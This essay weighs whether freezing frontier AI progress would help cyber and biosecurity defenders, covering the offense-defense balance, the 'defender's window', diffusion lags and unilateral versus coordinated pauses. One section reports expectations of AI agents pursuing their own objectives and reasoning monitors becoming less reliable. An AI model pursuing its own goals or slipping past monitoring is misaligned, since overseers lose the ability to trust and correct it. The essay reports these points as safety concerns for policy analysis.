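Even if better models help defenders a great deal, as in the third row, a freeze leaves fewer flaws open. Continued progress does better only when new models are running out of old flaws to find. With the improvements in the last two rows, progress does better when each new model finds fewer than about 415 old flaws. Someone who agrees with Bobby Holley that defects are finite therefore has less reason to want a freeze than someone who expects each new model to find another kind of flaw.

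A freeze would also help slow institutions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) observes that understanding a new technology and developing a suitable response already takes years, and that faster AI progress may not speed this up. It also warns that officials in a hurry may adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. During a freeze, a legislature that took three years to write a law could at least expect it to fit the technology when it passed.

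Defenders get the full benefit of a freeze only if they know that AI capability will stay fixed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that the worst cyber risks might never appear if progress stalled, but argues that planning on this is risky because AI has previously advanced suddenly after apparent lulls. After a technical plateau, a cautious company would still have to prepare for stronger models. Under an agreed halt, it could be more confident that none were coming, for as long as it expected the agreement to last.

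### Does technology change the balance at all?

The case for a freeze depends on better AI making defense harder. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hacking has neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per person show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes.

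Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to secure their own computers. If this is right, defenders would gain little from a freeze and lose little from progress.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, which describes two particular opponents, usually contesting a particular territory. Strong defenses can raise the death toll by making wars last longer, as in the First World War. The paper also finds that conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide were unprecedented before 1600 but have happened several times a century since. One commenter suggested that this is partly because wars that used to be local and scattered now involve much of the world at once.

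The reply's most relevant point for a freeze is that a temporary advantage can be enough to cause permanent harm. If a stronger neighbor destroys a society, a later return to balance doesn't help that society. Victims can recover from most cyberattacks, so this matters less for a stolen database than for a pandemic.

Tabarrok's explanation also fits states better than criminals. A ransomware gang has few computers to protect, and a lone attacker with a pathogen may not care about surviving. A balance that looks stable over decades can still include several bad years while defenders catch up, and a freeze could make those years easier.

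### Training smarter models for defense

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls the need for defenses against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives, and he worries about engineered pathogens that AI might help create. He wants powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

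The strength of this argument against a freeze depends on where the threats come from. If they come mostly from future models, a freeze that bound everyone would prevent both the threats and the better defenses. Defenders most need smarter models when someone else is still training smarter models that attackers could use. Some threats would remain even under a complete freeze, including criminals with open-weight models as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. A better model could help against those.

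But a better defensive model would usually be a better attack tool too. Bengio and colleagues warn of this with tools that detect software vulnerabilities. Attackers would probably have a similar open-weight model within months, and defenders would then need an even better one.

Pachocki also warns that the need for defense must not "become an excuse for recklessness". A defensive AI needs access to the systems it protects, so its owner has to be able to trust it. OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. He doesn't think any company has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared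 safety standards.

### Better models or wider use?

Schneier expects the short term to be more dangerous, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. He thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage, because AI will write more secure software as it gets better at programming. Whether a freeze would prevent that advantage depends on how much of the work existing models can do.

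They can do some of it. Schneier expects developers to have AI find and fix flaws as a normal part of their work, and many companies have started. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If developers caught a third of new security flaws before release, the 200 open flaws in the earlier example would fall to about 133. Catching 90% of new flaws, as that example also assumed, may require a better model or much better use of the current one.

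OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how much defenders can gain by using models better. More than 250 people worked with the company's latest cyber models to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems. The models' early severity ratings were too broad, so staff improved the instructions and tested the ratings repeatedly. They also built isolated copies of services where agents could test suspected attacks. After that check, only 0.81% of the findings were false positives, and OpenAI reversed only 0.53% of its fixes. OpenAI also had to work out which team owned each system and get finished patches deployed everywhere. A smarter model might have helped a little, but most of the work was organizational. These are OpenAI's own figures, though, and few companies can assign 250 people to such a project.

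In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman writes that when he asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. A personal website is far easier to repair than a hospital network, but a school or small business could get similar help with its website and email settings.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026) that the outcome depends on who adopts AI and how fast. He thinks defenders have more people, more computing power and more reason to change, since skilled attackers could already break into any organization they wanted. The NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn suggests that less skilled attackers also had plenty to gain.

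Better models would matter most for the hardest work, such as the complicated patches that public models could not handle in 1Password's study, and for the quality of new code. According to Favaro and Clark, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so the number of new flaws would still grow if the code only matched human quality. Brockman says OpenAI has begun training models to write "superhumanly secure code", and hopes that models' mathematical skill will let them prove that programs are secure.

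A freeze could stop that training, unless an agreement exempted narrow defensive work. An exemption would be hard to write, because a model that can avoid a mistake can probably also find it in other people's code. Schneier's prediction could come true during a freeze for well-funded programs that their makers scan and update. For the growing amount of code that AI writes and nobody reviews closely, the prediction depends more on better models.

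### The defender's window

OpenAI calls the gap between frontier and open-weight models the "defender's window", because approved defenders can use the frontier model while attackers are limited to models they can download. This is the adaptation buffer from the defender's side. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned on August 27, 2026, that organizations had only months to prepare. Their open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI), said defenders had "a limited window".

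Under a freeze, this window would close for good once open-weight models caught up, whereas continued progress keeps reopening it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, attributes the window to "rapid advances in AI", which it says give defenders a possibly temporary advantage.

Who benefits from an endless series of windows depends on how fast each defender can act. Let L be the diffusion lag, D the time a defender needs to protect a system against a new model, and G the time between new models. If each new model reveals fresh weaknesses, the system is exposed for this share of the time:

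exposed share = min(1, max(0, D − L) / G)

If attackers get each model six months after defenders do, and a new model comes out every three months, a browser that needs one month to respond to each model is never exposed. A company that needs seven months is exposed a third of the time, and one that needs nine is always exposed. Under a freeze, those two companies would each be exposed only once, for one month and three months respectively. Continued progress therefore suits fast defenders with early access, while slower ones would do better under a freeze.

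Many defenders never get early access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that price, poor infrastructure or another country's export decision can cut defenders off from frontier models that their adversaries use. Mosk similarly concluded that Glasswing's restricted release created an imbalance between firms in different countries. These defenders would gain something when the early-access period ended, because they could then download the same tools as everyone else.

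Most of the open letter's recommendations would make equal sense in a freeze. It advises organizations to fix their highest-risk weaknesses, use cheaper models for broad coverage and save frontier models for the hardest problems. For systems that can't be patched without disrupting an essential service, it calls for some other form of protection. Many of the signers sell AI or security products, so they have an interest in making the threat seem urgent, but the advice doesn't depend on models improving.

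### When only some developers stop

Everything so far assumes that the freeze binds everyone. Favaro and Clark think that having the option of a coordinated pause would be good for the world, but that a pause by one company would accomplish much less. It would change who leads without starting the wider discussion they think is missing. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe.

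A pause would be worthwhile only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Dawn (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to hold back potentially dangerous AI, saying it would no longer hold back such AI if rivals were close to matching its models.

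The effect of a freeze on defenders depends on which developers keep improving their models. If one American company stopped while its competitors kept selling better models, its customers could switch suppliers and little would change.

Defenders would be much worse off if all American companies stopped while Chinese developers continued and kept publishing their models' parameters. Once those developers caught up, new capabilities would first appear in models that anyone could download, so L would be zero. Even the browser that needs one month would be exposed after every new release. Developers could reduce this exposure by giving defenders each model before publishing it, but Z.ai allowed only two weeks for GLM-5.3.

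If one government secretly kept developing more capable AI while everyone else stopped, ordinary criminals would still be limited to the last public models. This would affect a corner shop little, but a rival government's defense ministry could face attacks that its own models had not helped it prepare for.

An international agreement looks distant. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A halt would preserve Anthropic's lead, which is a reason for someone else to set the terms, but its argument about unilateral pauses could still be right.

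The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that attackers will keep attacking whether or not the United States slows public access to frontier models, and that defenders stay vulnerable for longer while they wait for the best tools. This is a strong objection to a release halt or an American-only freeze, but a much weaker one to a freeze that also bound the developers whose models attackers use.

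### Would defenders use the time?

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which slows a disease without curing anyone. Their *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) argues that a head start is wasted unless someone sorts the findings, turns them into usable fixes and distributes them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also identifies repairing flaws, rather than finding them, as the constraint, and Glasswing's backlog of open-source flaws supports this.

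Money for AI access is becoming easier to get. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to help organizations such as water utilities and local governments, and aims for them to use it within six months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's network cost $168. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about six million such tests, far more than those organizations could act on. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support, and is starting a program to provide both.

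Urgency would be harder to maintain under a freeze. OpenAI gave its internal sprint priority over everything except critical business operations because its models were quickly becoming dangerous. If a freeze removed the fear of the next model, managers might return to other projects. The National Academies warned in 2026 that incentives often work against long-term resilience. The United States recently cut genomic surveillance even though the next pandemic is no less likely.

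As cheap models spread, more defenders would suffer cyberattacks each year, which would keep them aware of the danger. Governments might get no such reminder about biological threats until a catastrophe, so a freeze could easily lead them to spend less on biosecurity.

A temporary pause might sustain effort better than an open-ended one, because defenders would have a date to work toward. Favaro and Clark say a credible pause has to specify what would end it. Governments could include defensive work in those conditions, for example by requiring hospitals and water utilities to replace unsupported equipment before developers resumed. This would give AI companies a reason to help with the repairs, but also to press for weak standards, so someone independent would have to check the work.
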